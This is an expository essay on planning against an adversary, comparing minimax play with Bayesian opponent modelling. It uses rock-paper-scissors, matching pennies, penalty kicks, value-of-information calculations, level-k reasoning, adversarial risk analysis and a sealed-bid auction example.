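# Planning against an adversary: modelling its decisions or assuming no model of it

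## The decision problem and the two ways to treat an adversary

Planning against an adversary is a problem in decision theory and game theory. An agent has to choose what to do when the result depends partly on an adversary, another decision-maker whose gains are wholly or largely the agent's losses. Examples include poker, penalty kicks and defending a computer network. Planning for bad weather is not an example, because the weather does not try to predict what the agent will do.

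Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example of the problem. Two players choose at the same time. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, paper beats rock, and equal choices draw. An agent playing a stranger can watch the stranger's moves, predict the next one and play whatever beats it. Or it can choose each move at random with equal probability, so that on average it wins as often as it loses, whatever the stranger predicts or intends.

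Both approaches have drawbacks. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, point out that a player who wants to win must predict the opponent without becoming predictable in the process. A player who chooses uniformly at random can't be predicted, but only breaks even on average, even against an opponent who always plays rock.

In 2012 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared these two approaches and tentatively favoured the second. Testing his argument requires a few definitions.

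### Predicting the adversary

A utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities it might bring, each weighted by its probability. This differs from average money. *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) compares a sure 999,999 with an even chance of two million or nothing. Most people take the sure payment if the units are dollars, but an agent that maximises expected utility takes the gamble if the units are utilities. The usual reason for maximising expected utility is a 1944 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which derives the rule from a short list of conditions on preferences between gambles. The payoffs in a game are utilities.

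To compute an expected utility, the agent needs probabilities. Its prior is the set of probabilities it holds before seeing any evidence, and its posterior is the set it holds afterwards. The agent gets from one to the other with Bayes' theorem. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to one. For example, the agent might think the stranger is equally likely to be a random player or a lopsided one who plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15. The stranger then plays paper, which has a probability of 0.60 under the lopsided hypothesis and one third under the random one. The posterior probability of a lopsided player therefore rises from 0.50 to about 0.64.

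*Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) gives an example in which an opponent has played rock 25 times, paper 60 times and scissors 15 times in 100 rounds. An agent that assumes the opponent will keep playing at these frequencies can work out its best response, the action or strategy with the highest expected payoff against a given opponent strategy. If a win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, the agent should play scissors, which has an expected payoff of 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35 a round, compared with 0.10 for paper and −0.45 for rock.

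An opponent model is anything that gives probabilities for the adversary's next move based on the history so far. Raw move counts are a crude example. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* also includes an opponent who repeatedly plays rock, paper, scissors in that order. Each move comes up equally often, so an agent relying on counts cannot tell this opponent from a random one and expects no gain from any move. An agent whose model can represent the cycle would win every round.

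### Two games and their payoffs

A two-player game is zero-sum when the players' payoffs sum to zero in every outcome, so a table of the agent's payoffs describes the whole game. In matching pennies, each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails, and the agent wins if the coins match.

| Matching pennies: agent's payoff | Adversary: heads | Adversary: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent: heads | +1 | −1 |
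| Agent: tails | −1 | +1 |

Rock-paper-scissors is the same contest with a third action and the possibility of a draw.

| Rock-paper-scissors: agent's payoff | Adversary: rock | Adversary: paper | Adversary: scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent: rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Agent: paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Agent: scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A pure strategy is a single action, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution from which the player draws an action. When both players use mixed strategies, the agent's expected payoff is the average of the table's entries, each weighted by the probability that the players choose the corresponding pair of actions.

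### Playing without a prediction

The agent's minimax strategy, which many textbooks call the maxmin or safety strategy, is the one with the highest worst-case expected payoff. Shoham and Leyton-Brown suggest imagining that the agent first commits to a mixed strategy, and that the adversary then learns this strategy, but not the action that will be drawn from it, and picks the reply that minimizes the agent's expected payoff.

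It sounds like a poor position to bargain from. The theorem that founded the subject shows that in zero-sum games it costs nothing. Write E(x, y) for the agent's expected payoff when it plays mixed strategy x and the adversary plays y. Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a number V, the value of the game, such that

max over x of [min over y of E(x, y)] = V = min over y of [max over x of E(x, y)].

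On the left side, the agent commits to a strategy first and the adversary replies, while on the right side the order is reversed. The two sides are equal, so it makes no difference who reveals a strategy first.

Matching pennies gives an easy check of the equality. Suppose the agent shows heads with probability p. It expects p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 against heads and 1 − 2p against tails. The smaller of these is at most 0, and equals 0 only when p = 1/2, so the left side is 0. Now suppose the adversary shows heads with probability q. The agent expects 2q − 1 from showing heads and 1 − 2q from showing tails. The larger of these is at least 0, and equals 0 only when q = 1/2, so the right side is also 0. The equality fails if both players must use pure strategies, because the agent then loses 1 if it commits first and wins 1 if it replies.

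A short proof uses the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies each of which is a best response to the other. John Nash showed in 1951 that every finite game has at least one. Shoham and Leyton-Brown take any such pair in a zero-sum game. The adversary's best response holds the agent to the lowest payoff the agent's strategy allows, so the equilibrium payoff cannot exceed the agent's best worst-case payoff. It cannot be lower either, because the agent could then do better by switching to its minimax strategy. The same reasoning from the adversary's side shows that the equilibrium payoff also equals the lowest payoff to which the adversary can be sure of holding the agent. In these games, minimax strategies and equilibrium strategies are therefore the same.

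If a zero-sum game has several equilibria, an agent can play its strategy from one while the adversary plays its strategy from another, and the result is still an equilibrium. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) describes this property as special to zero-sum games. It lets the agent compute its strategy without guessing which equilibrium the adversary will play. In other games, that guess can matter a great deal. For example, a couple may want to spend the evening together but have to choose separately between two films. Both choosing the same film is an equilibrium, whichever film it is, but if they choose different films, they both get nothing.

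The minimax strategy need not give every action the same probability. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Maxmin Strategies*, use the example of a penalty kick. A kick to the left scores with probability 0.6 if the goalkeeper dives left and 0.8 if the goalkeeper dives right. For a kick to the right, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.7. The kicker's minimax strategy is an even split between left and right, which scores 75% of the time whichever way the goalkeeper dives. The goalkeeper's is to dive left a quarter of the time, which holds the kicker to the same 75%. Both strategies are calculated from the scoring probabilities alone, without any information about either player's habits. If this particular goalkeeper dives left half the time, a kicker who knows it can kick right and score 80% of the time, compared with 75% for the even split.

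Playing safe gives up that five per cent, while acting on a prediction can make an agent exploitable. A strategy's exploitability is the difference between the value of the game and the strategy's expected payoff against the opponent that does it most harm. In rock-paper-scissors, the random player has exploitability 0. The lopsided player has exploitability 0.35, since an opponent who always plays scissors wins that much per round on average. But "always scissors", the best response to the lopsided player, has exploitability 1, because an opponent who switches to rock wins every time. An agent that exploits the lopsided player this way therefore becomes more exploitable than the lopsided player. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on exploiting opponents in games with hidden information, starts from the same trade-off between equilibrium play, which wins less than it could against weak opponents,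 and a best response, which can be highly exploitable if the model of the opponent is wrong.

### Steinhardt's statement of the contrast

Steinhardt discussed adversaries briefly in a longer comparison of Bayesian and frequentist statistics. He began with the standard Bayesian set-up, which consists of an unknown state of the world θ, a prior over θ, the probability of each observation in each state, and a utility U(θ; a) for taking action a in state θ. The agent updates its prior on its observations and takes the action with the highest expected utility.

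Steinhardt extended this rule from a single decision to planning by defining U recursively. The utility of acting now is the utility that an identical agent will get after seeing one more observation and making the next choice. That agent's utility depends on a still later copy, and so on until the problem ends. When the agent faces an adversary, the adversary takes the place of the copy, and the agent values an action by what it can still obtain after the adversary responds. To predict that response, the agent must model how the adversary chooses, including what the adversary expects the agent to do. An opponent model that contains the adversary's own model of the agent is called a recursive model, and its nesting depth is the number of layers.

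In matching pennies, an agent that wants to match and expects heads shows heads. An adversary that foresees this shows tails, so the agent should show tails too. But an adversary that also foresees that switch goes back to heads. Each extra layer of prediction reverses the agent's best choice, and a player loses to an opponent who reasons exactly one layer further.

Steinhardt thought that the recursive method "doesn't actually work that well" because modelling other agents recursively takes a lot of computation, and because an agent will do poorly if the adversary is "more complicated than our model can capture". His extreme case is an adversary that can run the agent's own program. He concluded that it is often much better not to assume a model of the adversary, and pointed to the multiplicative weights method, a way of choosing actions that has a guarantee against arbitrary opponents.

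He presented these points as remarks, not results. He did not say how fast the required computation grows with nesting depth or bound how much an agent loses when the adversary goes beyond its model, and his claim relies heavily on the word "often". He also granted that Bayesian methods are superior whenever the agent can obtain a good prior and good average performance is enough. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether an agent can obtain a good prior over adversaries, and how difficult that is.

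### No model, the worst case, and a guarantee

Assuming no model of the adversary is easily confused with assuming the worst or having a guarantee before play starts. Some small examples show how the three differ.

An agent without a model of the other player doesn't have to be a pessimist. Shoham and Leyton-Brown describe a game in which the agent picks top or bottom and the other player picks left or right. Top gives the agent 100 against left and slightly less than 1 against right. Bottom gives it 2 against left and exactly 1 against right. Minimax uses no probabilities and chooses bottom, because bottom's worst payoff is slightly higher than top's. An agent that has no probabilities for the other player, but no reason to suspect malice either, might instead compare how far each choice could fall short of the best reply to what the other player actually does. Top could fall short by a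 tiny amount and bottom by 98, so the agent picks top.

Assuming the worst can itself be a model of the adversary. *Game Theory (Part 15)* explains the minimax strategy by saying that the player assumes the opponent will choose whatever minimises the player's expected payoff, which is reasonable when one side's winnings are the other's losses. Shoham and Leyton-Brown defend the same strategy without that assumption, because it guarantees a minimum payoff however the others behave. Jackson and colleagues give both motives, describing a conservative agent and a "paranoid agent who believes everyone is out to get him". The two motives can lead to different play even in matching pennies. An agent that predicts a perfect adversary, one showing heads exactly half the time, expects the same payoff from heads and tails and so has no reason to avoid showing heads every round, whereas an agent that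 wants the guaranteed minimum has a reason to choose by tossing a coin.

The worst case also depends on whether the agent may randomise. Steinhardt illustrated worst-case reasoning with a hidden number between 1 and N. The agent can stay out and get 0, or name a number, gaining 1 if it differs from the hidden number and losing 1 if it matches. A worst-case reasoner limited to pure actions stays out, while a Bayesian who thinks every number equally likely names one and expects (N − 2)/N, or 0.98 when N is 100. Steinhardt set mixed strategies aside to keep the example simple. If they are allowed, the worst-case reasoner can do as well as the Bayesian, because naming a number at random gives an expected gain of (N − 2)/N whatever the hidden number is. Randomising does not always help. If all actions end equally badly in one possibility, and no action can do worse in any other, then every action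 has the same worst case and worst-case reasoning gives no basis for choosing between them.

Optimising for the worst case does not by itself provide a guarantee. When a reader suggested that an agent in need of guaranteed performance could simply include that need in its utility function, Steinhardt replied that a guarantee means being confident, before the algorithm runs, that it will reach some threshold. Suppose a task requires 3, and policy A yields 1 in the worst case while policy B yields 2. Optimising for the worst case selects B, but no method of choosing between A and B can guarantee a 3. The designer has to find a third policy, or a further true assumption about the situation that rules out the bad cases. Steinhardt saw this as the practical use of asking for guarantees, because designers who can't find one know they have more work to do.

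Guarantees always depend on assumptions, and a Bayesian agent can have a guarantee too. Steinhardt's later and more partisan essay, *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, pairs each kind of guarantee with its assumption. The Bayesian assumes that the prior generated the data, and is then guaranteed to do at least as well as any other method. The frequentist assumes that at least one model in some family predicts well, and gets a limit on error that holds even if an adversary picks the data. The frequentist assumption is weaker, but it only guarantees doing nearly as well as the best model in the family, which is still bad if every model is bad. Even the random player's guarantee of breaking even at rock-paper-scissors holds only if the adversary cannot see or predict the agent's random bits, though it may know the agent's entire program.

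## How a Bayesian agent looks ahead and values information about an opponent

An agent usually gets to predict its adversary more than once, and each move it sees can improve its later predictions. An action may therefore be worth taking partly for what it reveals about the adversary. Bayesian planning accounts for both the action's payoff and the value of this information in a single calculation.

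The agent's belief, b, is its current probability distribution over the kinds of opponent it might be facing. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, wrote down the calculation for an agent that is also still learning the rules and payoffs of the game. For an agent that knows the rules and wants the highest total over a fixed number of rounds, their equations simplify to

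V(n, b) = max over a of [ r(a, b) + sum over o of Pr(o | a, b) × V(n − 1, b′) ], with V(0, b) = 0.

V(n, b) is the value of holding belief b with n rounds left. To find it, the agent first calculates the expected payoff this round, r(a, b), for each action a. For each observation o that might follow, it uses Bayes' theorem to find its new belief b′, then looks up the value of b′ with one fewer round left. It averages these values, weighted by the probabilities of the observations, and adds the result to r(a, b). The agent then picks the action with the highest total. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier let the opponent's strategy depend on the history of play, so the equation also covers opponents that react to what the agent does.

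An action that reveals more about the opponent leads to beliefs that support better choices later, which raises the second part of the action's total. The equation therefore already includes the value of information, which is the gain in expected payoff from seeing an observation before choosing, without a separate reward for exploration. As Chalkiadakis and Boutilier point out, this means the agent needs no separate exploratory actions.

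### What it is worth to see a move

Suppose the agent wins matching pennies by matching, and its opponent shows heads with probability either 0.8 or 0.2. The two types are equally likely, and the opponent never changes type. Before seeing any plays, the agent assigns heads a probability of 0.5, so it expects a payoff of 0 whatever it does.

If the agent sees that one of the opponent's earlier moves was heads, the probability that the opponent is the 0.8 type rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The agent now predicts heads with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and it expects a payoff of 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36 from showing heads. Seeing tails would have been just as useful, because the agent would then show tails and expect the same payoff. If the agent knew the opponent's type, it would expect 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

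With one round left, seeing a move is worth 0.36 to the agent. With several rounds left, the value depends on what the agent will see during play. If the agent sees no moves until the players settle up at the end, the early look improves every round, so with n rounds left it is worth 0.36n. If the agent sees each move after the round anyway, the look is worth much less, because it only puts the agent one observation ahead. Let v(k) be the expected payoff of a round played after k observations. The agent collects v(1) + v(2) + … + v(n) with the look and v(0) + v(1) + … + v(n − 1) without it. The difference is v(n) − v(0), which equals v(n) because v(0) = 0. With ten rounds left, the look is worth 3.6 if the moves are hidden and about 0.58 if they are visible.

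| Moves seen | Expected payoff per round |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.475 |
| 4 | 0.475 |
| 5 | 0.530 |
| Type known | 0.6 |

Seeing a second move has no value on its own. If it agrees with the first, the agent acts as it already would have, and if it disagrees, the agent is back at even odds and expects 0 from either action. But the second move can make a third worth seeing. Suppose ten hidden rounds remain and each look takes 0.5 off the agent's payoff. An agent that has seen one move can take a second look, and then a third only if the second contradicts the first, which happens 32% of the time. On average, this plan gains 1.15 and takes off 0.66 for the looks. An agent that considers only one look at a time stops after the first move, because the second look alone would take off 0.5 and gain nothing.

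Practical agents often have to take this kind of shortcut. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier describe the full recursion as generally infeasible to solve, because the number of possible future beliefs grows quickly with the number of rounds. One of their approximations looks one observation ahead and then treats the belief as fixed, so it would miss the plan above.

### Free information and Good's theorem

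The payoffs in the table never fall as the agent sees more moves. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this holds for any free observation, under a few assumptions. Skyrms gives a short proof in *The Value of Knowledge*. Let g(k, j) be the contribution to expected utility from cases where the agent observes k and takes action j. An agent that decides now must choose one action for all observations, and gets the max over j of [sum over k of g(k, j)]. An agent that looks first can choose a different action for each observation, and gets the sum over k of [max over j of g(k, j)]. A sum of maximums is never smaller than the maximum of the sums. In the two-type game, showing heads contributes 0.18 when the observed move is heads and −0.18 when it is tails, while showing tails does the opposite. Deciding first gives 0.18 − 0.18 = 0, and looking first gives 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.36.

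Versions of this argument predate Good's. Frank Ramsey sketched one in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

The theorem has several assumptions, which Skyrms sets out with examples:

- The observation costs nothing and leaves the situation as it was. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry, and makes sure that it is dry by lighting it.
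- The agent is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' theorem and then choose the best action. Ulysses expected the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks were safe, so he had good reason not to hear it freely. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that agents often have grounds to doubt their own future updating, and that rationality can then require them to turn free information down.
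- The agent weighs outcomes by the probabilities of the states, without treating its own choice as evidence about them.

Skyrms uses Newcomb's problem to show what happens without the last assumption. In this problem, a good predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the agent to take a visible $1,000 as well. Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the action that would be the best news about the world. This agent takes only the closed box, but would refuse a free look inside, because after looking it would take the $1,000 as well whatever it saw, and knowing that it will do so is evidence that the box is empty. Good's theorem holds under causal decision theory, in which only an action's effects count.

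Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that the theorem may be false as general advice. They would instead advise an agent to make its action depend on the answer to a question, and to look first only when looking achieves that. The second look in the two-type game fits their point, because on its own it doesn't change what the agent does.

### When it hurts to be informed

Against an opponent, the assumption that gathering information doesn't change the situation can fail, because the opponent may play differently if it knows the agent will be informed.

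*Solution for Problem set 3*, a set of worked answers in game theory, includes a game where this happens. The game has two equally likely states, and the other player always knows which one holds. The other player chooses up or down, and the agent chooses left, middle or right. With the adjustable payoff set to a convenient value, the payoffs in the first state are as follows (the other player's is listed first).

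| First state | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.3 |
| Down | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

In the second state, the middle and right columns trade places. If the other player makes the same choice in both states, an agent that doesn't know the state does best with left, and the other player's best response to left is down in both states. This pair of choices is the game's only equilibrium, and it gives both players 2. An agent that knows the state prefers right in the first state and middle in the second. Down would then give the other player 0, so it switches to up, and the agent gets 0.3. If the agent learned the state secretly, the other player would still choose down and the agent would get 3. The loss therefore comes entirely from the other player knowing that the agent is informed.

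Seeing a rival's move can also leave a player worse off. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of two firms that choose how much to produce. If one firm will see its rival's output before choosing its own, the rival can produce more and force it to cut back. If production is free and the price is 1 minus total output, the firm that sees its rival's choice earns 1/16, compared with 1/9 when both choose at once.

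Extra information can't hurt an agent in a zero-sum game, at least when comparing the game's value with and without that information. An informed agent can still use every strategy it had before by ignoring what it learns, and the adversary gains no new strategies by knowing that the agent is informed. The agent therefore maximises the same worst-case payoff over a larger set of strategies, so the maximum can't go down. *Evaluating Information in Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information on Both Sides* (2010) confirms that in zero-sum games each player gains from knowing more, even when both have private information.

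The same argument applies to the worst-case payoff in the game shown in the table, where the agent can guarantee 0.2 without knowing the state and 0.3 when it knows. In that game, the agent loses the other player's cooperation, which had kept its payoff well above the guaranteed minimum. In a zero-sum game, equilibrium play gives the agent exactly its guaranteed minimum, so it has no such cooperation to lose.

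Even in a zero-sum game, an agent can lose expected payoff if a weak adversary discovers that the agent is tracking its moves. The 0.8 type, for example, can then switch to tossing a fair coin, which lowers the agent's expected payoff from 0.6 to 0. This is consistent with the theorem about zero-sum games, because 0 is the value of matching pennies.

### Probing an opponent

In the two-type game, the agent learns the same amount whichever side it shows, so it can choose the action with the best immediate payoff. It has to decide whether to explore when finding out how the opponent responds requires an action with a lower immediate payoff.

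The iterated prisoner's dilemma is a common test of this. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Under one common set of payoffs, both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. The game isn't zero-sum, but each player can gain at the other's expense. In *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems*, Carmel and Markovitch (1997) built an agent that learns a model of its rival in this game. It did better than non-adaptive agents and reinforcement learners, which learn from rewards, and adding exploration improved it significantly. In *How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally*, Carmel and Markovitch (1998) replaced the single model with a distribution over models. The new agent judged each action by its long-run contribution to both payoff and knowledge of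 the opponent, and it beat agents that explored in other ways.

Looking ahead matters most when the agent can't undo the effects of testing its opponent. Suppose the opponent either always cooperates or is "grim", meaning that it cooperates until the agent first defects and then defects forever. The agent can find out which type it faces only by defecting, because both types cooperate as long as it does. But if the opponent is grim, it will never cooperate again after that test.

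Let q be the probability that the opponent always cooperates. After a first defection, the agent should keep defecting, and it expects 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q in each later round, compared with 3 from continued cooperation. The probe is therefore worthwhile only if q is above one half, in which case the agent should defect at once. If q is below one half, it should cooperate until the last round and defect then, when the opponent can no longer retaliate. This holds for any game of two or more rounds. An agent that explores by defecting at random in 5% of rounds has a 99.4% chance of triggering a grim opponent's retaliation at some point in 100 rounds, however low its estimate of q.

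Chalkiadakis and Boutilier tested Bayesian agents on a related problem in which searching for the best outcome can incur penalties. Two agents receive the same payoff, which averages 10 if they coordinate on either of two good pairs of actions and 2 if they choose a safer pair, but they incur a penalty if they aim for different good pairs. Besides the one-observation lookahead, the experiments used an approximation that estimates how much the agent would gain by learning an action's true value and adds that gain to the action's expected value. *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 1999) had used the same idea for agents acting alone, measuring the benefit of exploring as the expected improvement in future decisions.

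With an average penalty of 20, methods designed to steer exploration towards the best outcome found it in almost all of 30 runs. Both Bayesian agents still got more total reward once later rewards were discounted, because they incurred fewer penalties. They weren't best in every setting, and a general-purpose learner beat one of them when the discounting was heavy. With a penalty of 100 and good prior information about the rewards, the two Bayesian agents mostly settled for the safe pair, in 22 and 23 of 30 runs. These results are good evidence that an agent can do better by weighing what it might lose by exploring. They are weaker evidence about adversaries, since the two players wanted the same thing and neither could gain by misleading the other.

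Many reinforcement learners explore optimistically, assuming that whatever they haven't tried may turn out well. Loftin, Saha and colleagues show in *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that this can waste time in zero-sum games.

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, is an alternative to lookahead that takes less computation. In each round, the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts as if that hypothesis were true, and updates on the result. It only has to find the best response to one type of opponent at a time, and it keeps trying alternatives as long as they remain plausible.

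This shortcut lowers the agent's payoff, because the agent never calculates whether exploring is worthwhile. In the two-type game, after seeing one heads, it still draws the 0.2 type a fifth of the time and shows tails. Its expected payoff is 0.8 × 0.36 − 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.216, compared with 0.36 for always showing heads at that point, and it learns nothing extra by showing tails. The loss is much larger against a possibly grim opponent. If q is 0.1, the agent has a one-in-ten chance of defecting in each round until it first defects, which happens around round ten on average. Over 100 rounds against a grim opponent, it gets about 122 points, while an agent that looked ahead would get 302.

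### What a perfect opponent model would be worth

Before building an opponent model, a designer might want to know how much a perfect one could add. In matching pennies, seeing the adversary's next move raises the agent's payoff from 0 to 1. Young and Belmonte (2020), in *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information*, study games in which one player can buy this information from a broker who only sometimes answers, and can pay more for a better chance of an answer. In matching pennies, a broker who answers with probability 0.3 is worth 0.3 a round, because the agent wins whenever the broker answers and can break even the rest of the time.

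*The Environment Value of an Opponent Model* (Borghetti, 2010) generalises the calculation. A designer first solves the game for its equilibrium value, then solves it again with the rules changed so that the agent sees whatever a perfect model would predict and the opponent knows this. The difference between the two values is the most that a model of that kind can add against an opponent that plays its equilibrium strategy. This difference depends only on the game, so the designer can compare kinds of model without knowing who the opponents will be.

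Borghetti's main example is a convoy choosing between two roads. The convoy scores 1 for arriving by the short road, 0.5 for arriving by the long road, and -1 if an ambush succeeds. The enemy has zero, one or two ambush teams, each equally likely, and each team on the convoy's road succeeds half the time. With no intelligence, the game is worth 0.300 to the convoy. Knowing whether there is a team on the short road raises this to 0.416, and knowing how many teams the enemy has raises it to 0.395, so the convoy should watch the road. But if each team succeeds only 33% of the time, counting the teams is better, with a gain of 0.084 compared with 0.078 for watching the road.

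In a small war game where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, Borghetti found that seeing the opponent's next action on every turn added only 0.005 from the standard starting position. The average gain across all 35 evenly matched starting positions was 0.081. Seeing the opponent's action on the first turn alone added an average of 0.004, and nothing from the standard start.

Borghetti calls the result an upper bound, but it holds only against equilibrium opponents, because the agent can gain more against weaker ones. In matching pennies, knowing an equilibrium player's strategy is worth nothing, because that player chooses heads or tails with equal probability, whereas knowing which of the two lopsided types the agent faces is worth 0.6. For weaker opponents, Borghetti suggests averaging the gain over a known distribution of opponent types, and warns that the result is reliable only for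 that distribution.

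## Modelling how the opponent decides

The agent in the two-type game started with a list of possible opponents and learned from their moves. When there are no earlier moves to learn from, or the opponent has a reason to change how it plays, an agent can instead predict the opponent's action by working out what the opponent wants and believes, and which action would serve it best. This model is usually recursive, because the opponent's best action depends on what it expects the agent to do.

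### Level-k reasoning and the cognitive hierarchy

The economists Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson developed level-k reasoning in the mid-1990s. It starts with a level-0 player, who doesn't reason about anyone else and follows some rule, such as choosing at random or repeating old habits. A level-1 player assumes the opponent is at level 0 and plays the best response. A level-2 player assumes the opponent is at level 1, and so on.

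In rock-paper-scissors, suppose level 0 plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15. Level 1 then plays scissors, level 2 plays rock and level 3 plays paper. If level 0 favours rock instead of paper, the move at every level changes. If level 0 chooses uniformly at random, a level-1 player does equally well with any move, and the hierarchy gives no prediction. Careful reasoning at the higher levels can't correct a mistake about level 0, because each level takes its prediction from the one below.

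Level-k players also assume that everyone else is exactly one level below them. Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong dropped this assumption in their 2004 cognitive hierarchy model, where a player at level k thinks that opponents come from all the lower levels and knows their relative proportions. The model takes these proportions from a Poisson distribution, whose only parameter is the average level.

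With an average level of 1.5, there are 1.5 level-1 players and 1.125 level-2 players for every level-0 player. A level-3 player facing this mixture expects rock with probability 0.379, paper 0.166 and scissors 0.455. The best response is rock, with an expected payoff of 0.29. Under level-k reasoning, the same player would choose paper, which loses an average of 0.08 a round.

| Player | Level-k, level 0 favours paper | Level-k, level 0 favours rock | Cognitive hierarchy, level 0 favours paper |
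|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | scissors | paper | scissors |
| Level 2 | rock | scissors | rock |
| Level 3 | paper | rock | rock |

### Adversarial risk analysis

In rock-paper-scissors, both players know what the other wants. A real adversary may hide its aims, its resources and its beliefs. Adversarial risk analysis, which David Ríos Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks introduced in 2009, puts probability distributions on whatever the agent doesn't know about the opponent, then solves the opponent's problem. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, set it out for a defender and an attacker who choose at the same time. The defender proceeds as follows:

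1. Draw a possible attacker at random. The draw specifies his utilities, his probabilities for what would follow from each pair of choices, and his beliefs about what the defender will do.
2. Find the action that gives this attacker the highest expected utility.
3. Repeat many times. The share of draws in which an action comes out best is the probability that the attacker will choose it.
4. Choose the best response to these probabilities.

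In symbols, draw k consists of utilities u_k, outcome probabilities p_k and beliefs π_k about the defender's choice d. The simulated attacker's action is

a_k = the action a that maximises the sum over d and s of [ u_k(d, a, s) × p_k(s | d, a) × π_k(d) ],

where s is the outcome. The opponent model is the frequency of each action among a_1, a_2, and so on.

In the earlier penalty kick, a kick to the left scores with probability 0.6 if the goalkeeper dives left and 0.8 if he dives right. A kick to the right scores with probability 0.9 if he dives left and 0.7 if he dives right. If the goalkeeper believes the kick will go left with probability q, he expects to concede with probability 0.9 − 0.3q by diving left and 0.7 + 0.1q by diving right. He therefore dives left if q is above one half.

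The kicker doesn't know q, but thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.6. A third of this range is above one half, so she predicts a dive to the left with probability one third. She should kick right, which scores 76.7% of the time if the prediction is correct, compared with 73.3% for kicking left and 75% for her minimax strategy. But if her guess about his belief had been 0.05 lower, with q between 0.25 and 0.55, only a sixth of the range would be above one half, and she should kick left.

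Every goalkeeper in this simulation picks one side with certainty. The probabilities in the prediction come from the kicker's uncertainty about which goalkeeper she faces, and the goalkeeper himself may not be randomising.

Banks and colleagues call this uncertainty about the opponent's aims, beliefs and resources epistemic, and distinguish it from two other kinds. Aleatory uncertainty is about what happens once both sides have chosen, such as whether a shot goes in when the goalkeeper has dived the right way. Concept uncertainty is about how the opponent makes decisions, such as whether he looks for an equilibrium, reasons at level 1 or follows a habit. An agent that doesn't know which method the opponent uses can assign each a probability, derive a prediction from each, and average the predictions with those weights.

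The calculation is mechanical, but the agent has to supply its inputs. Banks and colleagues list the inputs needed for different kinds of opponent, beyond the agent's own utilities and outcome probabilities.

| Assumed opponent | What the agent must estimate |
|---|---|
| Non-strategic | How likely he is to take each action |
| Level 1 | His utilities, his outcome probabilities and his prediction of the agent |
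| Level 2 | His utilities and outcome probabilities, and the utilities, outcome probabilities and prediction of him that he attributes to the agent |
| Equilibrium-seeking | His utilities and outcome probabilities, and the utilities and outcome probabilities that he attributes to the agent |

Going from level 1 to level 2 replaces one estimate, the opponent's prediction of the agent, with three new ones. These are harder to make because they concern what the opponent thinks about the agent, which the opponent has good reason to hide.

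This nesting doesn't arise if the attacker sees the defender's choice before making his own. He then doesn't need to predict her choice, so she only has to estimate his utilities and outcome probabilities.

### A sealed-bid auction

Banks and colleagues illustrate the method with two bidders, Daphne and Apollo, who both want a first edition of von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book. Each submits one sealed bid, and the higher bidder gets the book and pays that bid. Raising a bid makes winning more likely but leaves less profit. If the book is worth v to a bidder, and a bid of x wins with probability F(x), the best bid maximises (v − x) × F(x).

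Daphne reasons at level 2, so she assumes Apollo is at level 1 and sees her as a level-0 bidder who offers a random fraction of what the book is worth to her. In his view, the probability that this fraction is at most p is p⁹, which makes the average fraction 90%. If he also thinks the book is worth 200 to her, he expects a bid of d to beat hers with probability (d/200)⁹. When the book is worth A to him, he chooses d to maximise his expected gain, (A − d) × (d/200)⁹. Setting the derivative to zero gives 9(A − d) = d, so he bids 0.9A.

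Daphne doesn't know A, so she gives it a triangular distribution between 140 and 200 that peaks at 170. She therefore expects her opponent's bid to fall between 126 and 180, with a peak at 153. If she bids x, where x is between 153 and 180, her chance of winning is 1 − (180 − x)²/1458. If the book is worth 175 to her, her expected profit is (175 − x) times this probability, which is highest when she bids about 156.2. She then wins 61% of the time and expects a profit of 11.5. The published example gives her best bid as 161.67, but her expected profit from that bid is only about 10.3.

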